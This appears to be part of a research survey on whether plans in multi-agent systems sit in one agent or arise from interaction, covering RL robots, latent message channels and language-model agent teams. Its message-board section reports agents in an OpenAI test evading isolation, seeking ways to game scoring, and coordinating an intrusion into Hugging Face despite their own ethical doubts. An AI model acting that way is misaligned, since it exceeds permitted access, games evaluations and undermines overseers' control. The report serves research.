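Signalling matters for the reading test because a plan may be readable from a message that no agent uses. Interrupting the interaction can change the plan only if an agent uses the messages it receives.

Some measures of listening are indirect. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a small network to predict an agent's action from the messages it had received. In a game where four predators hunt prey, the predictions generally improved with more bandwidth or a larger vocabulary. But if two predators see the same prey, one predator's message can predict the other's move even when the other ignores the message.

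*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) measured how much adding a communication channel increased reward. In one task, agents trained to send a compressed description of what they observed gained 0.807, while agents that learned their messages only from reward had no measurable gain (−0.030, with an uncertainty of 0.155). The increase in reward measures performance, and a large gain is fairly good evidence that at least one agent uses the messages. A gain near zero is harder to interpret, because helpful and harmful effects can cancel out.

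Changing the message during an episode is more direct, because researchers can hold everything else about the receiver fixed and see whether its action changes. The choice of replacement matters, since an agent that has never received a blank message may react to the blank itself rather than to the loss of information.

### Shared maps over a narrow channel

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, combined a limit on bandwidth with a study of internal units. Teams of usually two to four agents search a maze for a hidden target. Each agent sees only what is in front of it, builds a map and sends compressed parts of the map to others within range. For a sender $i$ and a receiver $j$, training minimises

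$$-I(m_i;O_j\mid S_j)+\beta\,I(S_i;m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the message, $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the agents' states and $O_j$ is what the receiver will observe next. The first term favours messages that tell the receiver something it doesn't know about its own future. The second penalises every bit that the message contains about the sender's state.

When Fang and colleagues reduced the bandwidth from 128 to 4 bits per step, the team's success rate fell from 73.5% to 64.4%. The success rate of a comparison system that broadcast everything fell from 67.6% to 28.6%. But even at 4 bits per step, an agent can send 400 bits in 100 steps, which is plenty to describe a few dead ends.

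Inside the network, some units responded to the agent's own position, others to its partner's, and some to both. Fang and colleagues call the second group "social place cells", after cells in the hippocampus that respond to another animal's position. They present these units as emergent, but the module that contains them receives the partner's velocity as an input and is trained to predict the partner's position and the distance between the two agents. It would therefore be surprising if the module as a whole didn't encode the partner's position, though the specialisation of single units is a finding.

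Disabling 20 units tuned to distance damaged the module's distance predictions more than disabling 20 random units, which shows that the module uses the tuned units to predict. Removing the whole module also made the team less efficient, but this could be because the rest of the system uses the module's distance estimate to decide when to communicate and, in training, to reward agents for spreading out. Neither test shows that a unit represents where the partner intends to go.

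The researchers also replaced a true message with one associated with a false target, and the receiver headed for the false target. This is good evidence that the content of messages guides behaviour. However, much of the planning happens within each agent by design, because a standard search algorithm computes its route to whichever region it has chosen. The researchers measured both performance and internal representation, but their results do not establish whether the division of the maze among the agents amounts to a joint plan.

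### Swapped messages between language models

Language models can send each other internal activations instead of text. These "latent channels" carry more information than words, but the receiver may not use it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate*, Zhang and Emu (2026) audited one such system using Qwen3 models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The receiver tried to solve a problem given the sender's message about that problem, a message about a different problem, a message the receiver had produced itself, or no message.

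The message about a different problem is the important control. It comes from the same sender, has the same form and is about equally long, so it is much closer to what the receiver normally gets than a blank or random numbers would be. If $U$ is the share of correct answers, the total effect of the channel splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{right}}-U_{\text{none}}=(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+(U_{\text{right}}-U_{\text{other}})$$

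| Model and test | Total effect (percentage points) | Effect of a message about another problem | Added by having the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school arithmetic | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, school arithmetic | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the smaller model does use the content of the message, but the channel seems to do nothing because the content only makes up for most of the harm the channel otherwise does. In the last row, the channel helps a good deal, but most of the gain remains even when the message is about the wrong problem.

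Giving the receiver a message it produced itself tests whether it needs a separate sender. On school arithmetic, the smaller model did no worse with its own message than with the sender's. On competition mathematics, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, and the mathematics results come from a single run, so the exact numbers could easily change. The audit measured accuracy and changes in the receiver's predictions, and probed whether a message reveals that the sender's own answer is correct. It did not look for a plan inside either model.

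*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of swap to models that write by repeatedly revising a draft, and varies when the message arrives. A correct message may be useless if it arrives after the receiver's answer is fixed. Similarly, a test that cuts off a team's messages after its plan has formed can fail to show how earlier messages helped form the plan.

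### Masking evidence changes what agents learn

In *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) varied what agents could read during training and then examined their messages. Four copies of a small language model work in sequence on an arithmetic problem in which numbers wrap around at 17. If the task is to start with 5, double it, add 3 and multiply by 4, the running values are 5, 10, 13 and 1. The first copy handles the starting number, and each later copy handles one operation. They communicate only by passing packets of activations from each copy to the next.

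Marincat trained ten pairs of teams on correct answers, without reinforcement learning. The teams in each pair differed only in a mask that restricted each copy in one team to its own part of the task, while every copy in the other team could read all of it. On new combinations of operations, the restricted team beat its partner by at least 20 percentage points in nine of the ten pairs. The median advantage was 76.5 points for two operations and 60.5 for three. Most of the teams that could read everything had memorised the training combinations and did little better than chance on new ones. Cutting the packets reduced every restricted team to chance.

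Swapping packets between tasks showed that six of the restricted teams had learned to send the running value. In the example, a packet from another task whose running value was also 13 should leave the answer at 1, while a packet with a value of 6 should change it to 7. On tasks that a team had originally answered correctly, replacement packets with the same value preserved the answer in 94 to 100% of cases, and those with a different value produced the predicted new answer in 74 to 100%. One team that could read everything also generalised well and needed its packets, but swapping packets with the same value preserved its answer in only 12 to 25% of cases. Its packets evidently depended on other details of the task.

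The mask hid information but also showed each copy which part was its own, and Marincat acknowledges that either effect could explain the advantage. A control in which every copy can read everything but has its own part marked would separate these explanations. The study also failed one of its preregistered criteria, since the restricted teams' median accuracy on three operations was 69.88% and the threshold was 70%. The ten pairs came from only five starting networks, so they are not ten independent repetitions.

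Marincat measured both performance and the content of the packets, so this study comes closer than the others to testing the two accounts. Together, the restricted copies compute something that none of them could compute alone. But the designer fixed their order and gave each copy its part, and nothing in the task requires comparing possible futures. The final packet also contains the whole answer. If that answer were a plan, an observer could read it from one place, so the team would fail the reading test.

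### An experiment to separate the accounts

None of these studies combines the tests needed to answer the question. An experiment could combine them in a larger version of the building where robots direct people to an exit. Sixty robots stand at junctions with three open passages each. Forty switches, set at random before each episode, determine which junctions are connected, so the map contains 40 bits. There are four possible exits, and halfway through the building a visitor must pass through one of four gates.

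Each robot sees only its own passages. The robots can communicate for ten rounds while the building is empty. Then a visitor enters and goes wherever the robot at each junction points, and the team earns a reward if the visitor reaches the open exit quickly. Passages that lead towards an exit often end in loops or long detours, so the team does better if it looks ahead. Because nobody moves during the ten rounds, a probe can't decode the plan from the visitor's position.

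The experimenters vary three things:

- **Goal visibility.** In the first round, every robot learns which exit is open, or only the robot beside it does, or half the robots learn one bit of its number and the rest learn the other.
- **Channel capacity.** The robots have no channel, one-bit messages, long messages, or boards at the junctions that their neighbours can read.
- **Memory.** The robots' networks either have memory or don't.

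This makes 24 conditions. With ten training runs for each, the experimenters would train 240 teams.

With one-bit messages, a robot receives at most 30 bits through its three passages in ten rounds, and its own view adds at most three more, so it cannot know the whole map. The team can still plan if the robot beside the exit knows the exit is open. That robot sends a 1, and every other robot passes on the first 1 it receives and points towards the passage it came through. The signal spreads through the building along the shortest routes. One robot could still learn the route, though, because two bits are enough to identify one of four gates.

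The experimenters then train two kinds of decoder. The first is a linear probe on each robot, trained to predict which gate the visitor will pass through. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The second, a joint decoder, uses linear probes to predict which way each robot will point, then follows those directions from the entrance. For comparison, the experimenters also apply the joint decoder to what each robot has seen for itself.

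The table shows what each possibility predicts for teams with memory and long messages in which every robot knows the exit. The last row is for teams with boards. **All the numbers are invented** and show only the expected pattern.

| Measurement (invented figures, %) | Every robot holds the plan | One leader holds it | Interaction computes it | Fixed local rules, no plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate read from the best single robot | 90 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
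| Gate read from all robots together | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Same joint decoder, using only what the robots saw | 40 | 40 | 40 | 95 |
| Gate readable by either decoder after messages stop at round 5 | 85 | 85 | 45 | 95 |
| Visitor takes the new gate after a transplant into one robot | 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Visitor takes the new gate after a transplant into all robots | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Visitor reaches the exit normally | 95 | 95 | 95 | 60 |
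| Same, after a newcomer replaces one robot at round 5 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 55 |
| Same, after someone wipes the boards before the visitor enters | 90 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

If the result depends on which robot the experimenters choose, the table gives the result for the robot with the largest effect. The two columns after the measurements belong to the individual account, and the interaction column belongs to the distributed account. A transplant replaces a robot's internal state with its own state from another episode that has the same map but a different exit and gate. A newcomer knows the team's message code but remembers nothing from the first five rounds.

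No single row is enough to tell the columns apart. A decoder can read the gate from all the robots together in every column, even when the robots only follow local rules, because the directions they are about to point in already determine the visitor's path. In the local-rules column, however, the decoder does just as well from the robots' own observations, so their messages add no information about the gate. The team depends on messages both when it has a leader and when its plan forms through interaction, but of these two cases, only the one with a leader lets the gate be read from a single robot's state.

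To check for lookahead, the experimenters can close a gate during the waiting period. If the robot at the entrance changes direction before anyone enters, the team has taken account of something many steps away. The experimenters can then repeat the single-robot probes on that robot to see whether it has information about which gate closed or has only received a better offer from another neighbour.

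It would also make sense to run every test first on hand-built teams whose plans are in known places: one that uses the wave, one with a leader that collects the map, and one that follows local rules. If the tests can't tell these apart, they won't be reliable on trained teams.

In the teams without memory, two agents can still preserve a fact if A sends it to B and B sends it back in the next round. The joint state of these teams therefore has to include messages in transit as well as the boards.

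### How the experiment could mislead

The joint decoder might compute the plan itself, as it could if each of the five robots had memorised only its own passages. A decoder that only follows directions avoids this, but it could miss a plan stored in another form. The experimenters could try decoders of increasing power and compare each with the same decoder on the raw observations. The joint decoder also has sixty times as many inputs as a probe on one robot, so it can more easily pick up accidental patterns. Testing both on new buildings would show whether it has.

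Interventions can also put the team into a state that never occurred in training. A robot with a transplanted memory may receive messages that contradict it, and a robot whose messages suddenly stop may behave erratically even if it has a plan. In Marincat's experiments, the one team that could read everything and generalised well fell from 84.3% on three operations to chance when he gave it the restricted mask. The nine restricted teams that he could retest also fell to chance when they could suddenly read everything. These drops don't show which information either kind of team had been using.

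The best control is a transplant that shouldn't change anything. The experimenters replace a robot's state with one from another episode that has the same map, exit and gate. If this cuts the team's success from 95% to 60%, a fall to 55% after a transplant with a different gate is almost no evidence about the plan. Experimenters should also replace a message with a real one from another episode, as in Zhang and Emu's audit. A blank message is useful only as an additional test.

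Retraining teams for each condition makes the conditions harder to compare. Teams that train with one-bit messages may learn a different strategy from teams that train with long ones, so the comparison shows where each team learned to put its plan, but not what the long-message teams would do with a narrower channel. Even agents trained in the same way can differ. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents separately to balance a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and extracted rules from their behaviour. The agents' rules overlapped substantially, but in new situations the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Ten training runs per condition might therefore produce several different answers about where the plan is, and their average could fail to describe any of the teams.

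The experimenters could instead train each team with a message capacity that varies between episodes. The robots would then be used to short messages, and the experimenters could change the capacity without retraining them. The team might still learn a separate strategy for each capacity, with a leader when messages are long and a wave when they are short. In that case, the same sixty robots would support the individual account in some episodes and the distributed account in others.

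## Groups of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can write their plans down, whereas an experimenter has to decode the plan of a robot or a game-playing agent from its activations. A language-model agent reads text, including its instructions, messages from other agents and the results of its own actions. In reply, it writes reasoning, messages, and commands for a program to carry out. Everything it has read and written so far is its context, which serves as its local history.

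### Plans in words

An agent can use a one-bit message to tell another which side of a hall the open exit is on, but a language-model agent can send a whole paragraph explaining the goal, the steps and the reasons for them. A plan that one member has worked out can therefore reach ten members within a minute. The paragraph can also stay in a shared file after its author has stopped running. The agents don't need to have learned a private code together, because they could already read before they met.

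Most groups of language-model agents were not trained as groups. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes the predominant design, used by frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, in which one model plays every role and each copy gets a different prompt for its role. Unlike the landmark agents, copies of a model trained alone had no chance to develop a convention by training together, so any fixed division of roles has to come from the designer's prompts or from habits that all the copies share.

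According to *TeamTR* (2026), most groups also work in a single shared text, where members take turns writing and read what the others have written. As with OpenAI Five, missing information can't explain why a member of such a group doesn't represent the plan. Groups whose members have separate contexts are more useful for comparing the two accounts.

### Groups trained together

Some researchers train language models as teams. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Multi-Agent Evolve, in which one model proposes problems, solves them and judges the solutions, and reinforcement learning improves all three roles together. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) treats a group of agents as a Dec-POMDP, trains them centrally and has them act separately. *Stronger-MAS* notes that most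 such efforts allow only limited interaction or fix the roles in advance.

If joint training updates all members at once, each has learned from episodes with teammates that no longer behave the same way. *TeamTR* proves that the resulting error can grow with the square of the number of agents, and updates one member at a time instead.

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, studied both the behavior and the rewards of small models trained jointly in three cooperative games. In one game, Cleanup, agents have to clean a river so that apples grow. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions, even with no dirt in view, and never turned to face the dirt first.

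Mao and Perrault therefore gave each agent a short menu of sensible options, such as "clean the dirt at (4, 5)", and had an ordinary program work out the route. Each agent also got its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the shared model. To train the adapters, they ran the same game several times and scored each run against the others:

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

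Here $R_k$ is the whole team's reward in run $k$, and every agent learns from the same $A_k$. If one cook delivers three soups in a run while the second cook stands still, and the team earns nothing in the other runs, training reinforces the second cook's standing still as well as the first cook's cooking.

In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, one agent did all the work while its partner stayed idle, and the team's reward was high. In another kitchen, the cooks could deliver soup only by passing items to each other, so a high reward meant that they cooperated. In Cleanup, some agents became cleaners and others eaters, although no prompt assigned these roles. In the third game, the agents learned to harvest without destroying the patches where the apples grow, but the reward hardly changed.

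A jointly trained team may therefore have no joint plan, even when it does well. If the Overcooked team with the idle cook had a plan at all, it was in the other cook. The study measured behaviour and did not examine the agents' internal states. A study of those states would have to count the menu as part of an agent's local history. The program that filters the menu can use facts outside the agent's view, and the agent can infer some of them when an option appears or disappears. The program also plans the routes, which leaves the model less to plan.

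### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether agents that can't communicate still act as more than a collection of individuals. In each round, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number. The group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's numbers or know how many agents there are, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

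Suppose the target is 243. If all ten agents name the same number, the total is a multiple of ten and can't be 243. They can alternate forever between 24, which gets the feedback "too low", and 25, which gets "too high". If three of them go up to 25 while the other seven stay at 24, the total is 243. The agents have to behave differently without being able to agree on who does what.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation and a personality, and the third added to the persona an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of his measures of synergy, information available only from several sources together, compares how well the group predicts its own next error with how well its members do:

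$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s number was from an equal share of the target. A positive $S$ means that the group's error contains more information about the next error than the sum of what each agent's number provides separately. The measure can miss synergy in groups with a lot of redundancy, because it subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it.

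| Prompt | Synergy by this measure | Do three agents' numbers predict the group's next error? | Lasting differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Above zero (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.97) | Fewest |
| Persona | Above zero (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.85) | More |
| Persona and thinking about others | Above zero (p = 0.02) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Most |

The evidence for synergy comes from all the groups together. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, no more than chance would produce. With the third prompt, three agents together predicted the group's next error, but the best pair did about as well. Riedl concludes that the stability came from agents aligning in pairs and with the shared feedback, rather than from more complex combinations.

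The prompts changed how the groups coordinated but had no significant effect on how often they succeeded. The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), though neither did by itself. Synergy helped more in groups with more redundancy, and redundancy helped more in groups with more synergy. Riedl interprets redundancy as alignment on the goal and synergy as complementary contributions. He also tested whether the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

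These results provide little evidence about planning. The measures use the numbers that agents named and extend only one round ahead, so they don't show whether any agent considered several future rounds. In the example, a group could reach 243 if three agents habitually reacted to "too low" and the others habitually kept their numbers. Even in a group that succeeds, no agent can work out the target from its local history, because it never learns the other agents' numbers. The game adds up the numbers and gives every agent the result, much like the box that coordinated agents by moving under their combined pushes. Riedl compared the groups with shuffled data and with models of agents that don't coordinate. These controls make coincidence a less likely explanation for the synergy, but they don't test for lookahead.

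Riedl also notes that the study covers a single task, that synergy is hard to estimate from short games, and that synergy, redundancy and success develop together, which makes it hard to tell which causes which. Three other capable models gave similar results, although Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about how to coordinate. A small Llama model usually kept swinging between too high and too low. Riedl and Rosas cite the experiment as support for their definition of emergence, but it is not independent confirmation because Riedl also wrote the study.

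### Plans with an assigned place

Designers of other groups decide in advance where to put the plan. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) describes a group that plans trips of three to seven days. Expert agents for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions search a database, and a compiler agent writes the itinerary. All agents read a public conversation, but only the expert that runs a search sees the raw results. In one version, the experts' results also go into a notebook that the compiler reads but the other experts don't. In another, an orchestrator chooses which agent speaks next.

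| System | Plans that meet every requirement, GPT-4o / Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Trips for which the system delivered a plan, GPT-4o / Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.25 / 7.5 | 91.25 / 91.25 |
| Group in a fixed order, no notebook | 1.25 / not given | 97.5 / not given |
| Same, with notebook | 5 / 15 | 96.25 / 96.25 |
| Notebook and orchestrator | 6.25 / 25 | 83.75 / 87.5 |

These percentages are all multiples of 1.25, as they would be with 80 test trips. If there were 80, the notebook increased the number of fully correct plans with GPT-4o from one to four, and the orchestrator added one more. A firmer result is that plans met 39.8% of the travellers' individual requirements with the notebook, up from 12.9% without it. For GPT-4o, this share fell to 24.7% with the orchestrator. The version with the orchestrator also prompted the model to reflect on its choices, so the comparison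 doesn't isolate the orchestrator's effect.

The trip plan is in the compiler and in the itinerary it writes. The notebook lists flights and hotels that might go into a plan, but choosing among them still takes planning, just as someone with all five robots' memories would still have had to work out the route. The orchestrator directs the conversation but never reads the notebook, so it doesn't have the details of the trip. An overseer who inspected only the orchestrator, because it has the most authority, would miss much of the plan.

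The interaction does contribute when the group has to revise its choices. In one example, the only vegetarian restaurant puts the trip over budget, so the group has to go back and save money on flights, which a fixed order doesn't allow. The orchestrator returned to the transport expert about 0.66 times per trip and to the hotel expert 0.63 times, and the share of failed hotel requirements fell from 24.5% to 11.0%. The conversation thus changed the plan as it formed, although each agent could read what the others had proposed.

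*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more strictly. A planner writes a plan and the next subgoal, an actor turns the subgoal into clicks and typing, and a memory manager retrieves records of earlier successes. On a set of web tasks, splitting a 7-billion-parameter model into planner and actor raised its success rate from 12.3% to 40.6%, and adding the memory manager raised it to 44.7%.

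To find out which role matters most, Wu and colleagues enlarged one model at a time and fitted the success rate $y$ to the model's size $x$:

$$y=\alpha\log x+\beta$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave 15.6. Wu and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. The ranking is plausible, but the actor's coefficient is three quarters of the planner's, and each line is based on only a few model sizes. The coefficients measure how much a better model helps in each role, not where the plan is. An actor receives the task and the current screen as well as the plan, so a large actor could ignore a poor plan and make its own.

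Wu and colleagues then trained the planner with reinforcement learning and left the other two models unchanged. Average success across their web benchmarks rose from 27.4% to 35.1%. They note that this isn't multi-agent reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the planner learns to work with partners that never adapt to it.

Assigning roles doesn't guarantee that the members keep to the goal. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of group with a single agent on 45 computing tasks. According to another model that judged each step, the groups went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, nearly always by repeating something an agent had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of their messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. Agents given a new subtask made up to 2.3 times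 as many tool errors in their first two steps as later, which suggests that they hadn't received enough background.

To remedy this, Shen and colleagues copy the original instruction into every member's context and record the plan as a growing graph of subtasks. Any agent can propose splitting its own task, and a program checks the proposal and passes each result to the agents that need it. No language model manages the whole graph. Every member therefore has the goal, but the full plan is in a record that several members wrote and none has to read in full. An experimenter who examined only the members could find the goal but miss the full plan.

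### A project on a message board

A much larger group formed in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Over five days, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

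Many agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score. One of them came to coordinate much of this work. It had received notes from an earlier agent that had the same task and was running out of budget. It compared several approaches, divided the work among hundreds of agents and wrote that it should delegate instead of owning everything. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share started near 20% and fell to about 5% as other coordinators became more active. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

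Much of this evidence supports the individual account. The coordinator stated its goals, considered ways to reach them and gave other agents work that served them. Many agents also had the same goal before any coordinator contacted them, because they were all trying to pass tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. A match between members doesn't by itself show that one directed the others, as with the guards who shared a random seed. Nearly all the agents were copies of two models, and about 95% were copies of one, which may be why they often understood messages that seem too short to make sense.

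But the project also outlasted its members. The agent that started the main board apparently thought the others had discovered messaging by themselves, so it is unlikely to have planned the organisation that grew from the board. When one line of research lapsed, the coordinator read the old reports and gave the work to new agents. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering, a teammate checked how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and took over after nobody objected.

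Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to obtain information that only others could use. But the researchers couldn't tell how difficult the milestones were or how much of the coordination helped. The group did not reach its main aim in the period they studied.

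This doesn't quite fit the distributed account, because individual agents wrote plans for large parts of the project, and the board connected those plans. The whole project may have been too large for any single agent to represent, since it was spread over tens of thousands of messages, but nobody tested this. An investigator could try to predict the group's next projects from the coordinator's context alone, then from the whole board, and see how much the rest of the board improves the predictions.

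OpenAI came close to running an experiment on 6 July, before the test began, when it replaced the system that agents had been using to exchange messages and so erased an earlier board. New agents were leaving messages again within a day of the first runs on 7 July. The tendency to set up a board must therefore have come from the models and their situation, while the particular projects depended on what agents had written on the board. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so part of the coordination may have come from training.

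The other event was a sudden loss of agents early on 12 July. A large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the intrusion. Activity then fell sharply, which would happen if the coordinators had held the plan, but also because so many ordinary agents had stopped and the intrusion had produced little that helped the agents pass their tasks. Wijk and colleagues mention both the loss of agents and the lack of results, and don't know why the agents stopped. The coordinator that sent about 10% of the assignments was not one of the main coordinators of the intrusion. By 13 July, another agent had become an important coordinator of the remaining work. To measure what coordinators contribute, an experimenter would have to stop only the coordinators in one copy of a group and the same number of randomly chosen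 agents in another.

The evidence has other limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on AI agents to read most of them and found that these agents made mistakes. The 10% estimate is uncertain because it compares two different ways of classifying messages. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential details. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

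### Written plans as evidence

The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, but probes may still be needed, because the text has to meet the same conditions as a pattern of activations: it must carry information about the goal, and the agent must act on it. If an agent writes "I will find out how the scoring works" and then does so, the obvious explanation is that it acted on that goal, but both conditions still have to be checked.

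Riedl's agents show how written reasoning can fail to explain an action. Some justified their guesses by citing their persona's past, such as years of experience with cattle. That experience never existed, so it can't have caused the guess. The persona may still have affected the guess in some other way, since agents with personas behaved more differently from one another than agents without them.

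In the message-board case, many agents noted in writing that the intrusion was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. In one exception, an agent asked the board whether it should contact an outside researcher, another objected, and the first dropped the idea, giving the objection as its reason. This written exchange probably did guide the agent's action.

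A mistaken belief provides stronger evidence. The agents inferred from a published paper that the scoring would include a check on how they had obtained their answers, and newcomers learned of it from the agents' notes. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but dealing with it took up most of the group's work for more than a day. The written belief explains this effort well, since there was no actual check to prompt it. This is the same kind of evidence as a robot driving to the wrong door because its internal state is out of date.

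It is harder to tell which of several written goals drove an agent. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the intrusion during its busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 agents cited information about the scoring, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 66 cited wider access to shared resources. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping other agents. Across all categories, including those not listed here, agents gave an average of 3.7 reasons each, so an agent might still have joined without one of them.

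The labelling model also acts as a powerful decoder. Like a probe that computes the answer itself, it can turn scattered remarks into a coherent motive that the agent never had. The investigators noticed that their AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They did not have time to check these labels in detail.

Messages to other agents need more caution than private reasoning because they may be meant to persuade. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably end the recruits' own chances, and pressed them by stressing how many agents would benefit. Such a message shows what the sender wanted the receiver to do, but the sender's actual reason may differ from the one it gave. Private reasoning can also become less reliable if training rewards it for looking good. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

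An experimenter can edit written plans more easily than activations. Suppose a planner tells an actor to compare the three cheapest kettles and buy the one with the best reviews. The experimenter replaces this with a plan from another episode, such as buying the first kettle in the list, and checks whether the actor follows it. As a control, the experimenter rewords the original plan without changing its meaning. If the actor also changes course after the rewording, it was responding to something other than what the plan says.

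An experimenter can test whether the planner's reasoning helps produce its plan by editing the reasoning before the planner writes the plan. If the plan changes to match the edit, the reasoning helped produce it. If the plan stays the same, the planner may have settled on it before it started to write, or may have worked it out again from the task description. The experimenter would then have to look for the goal in the activations.
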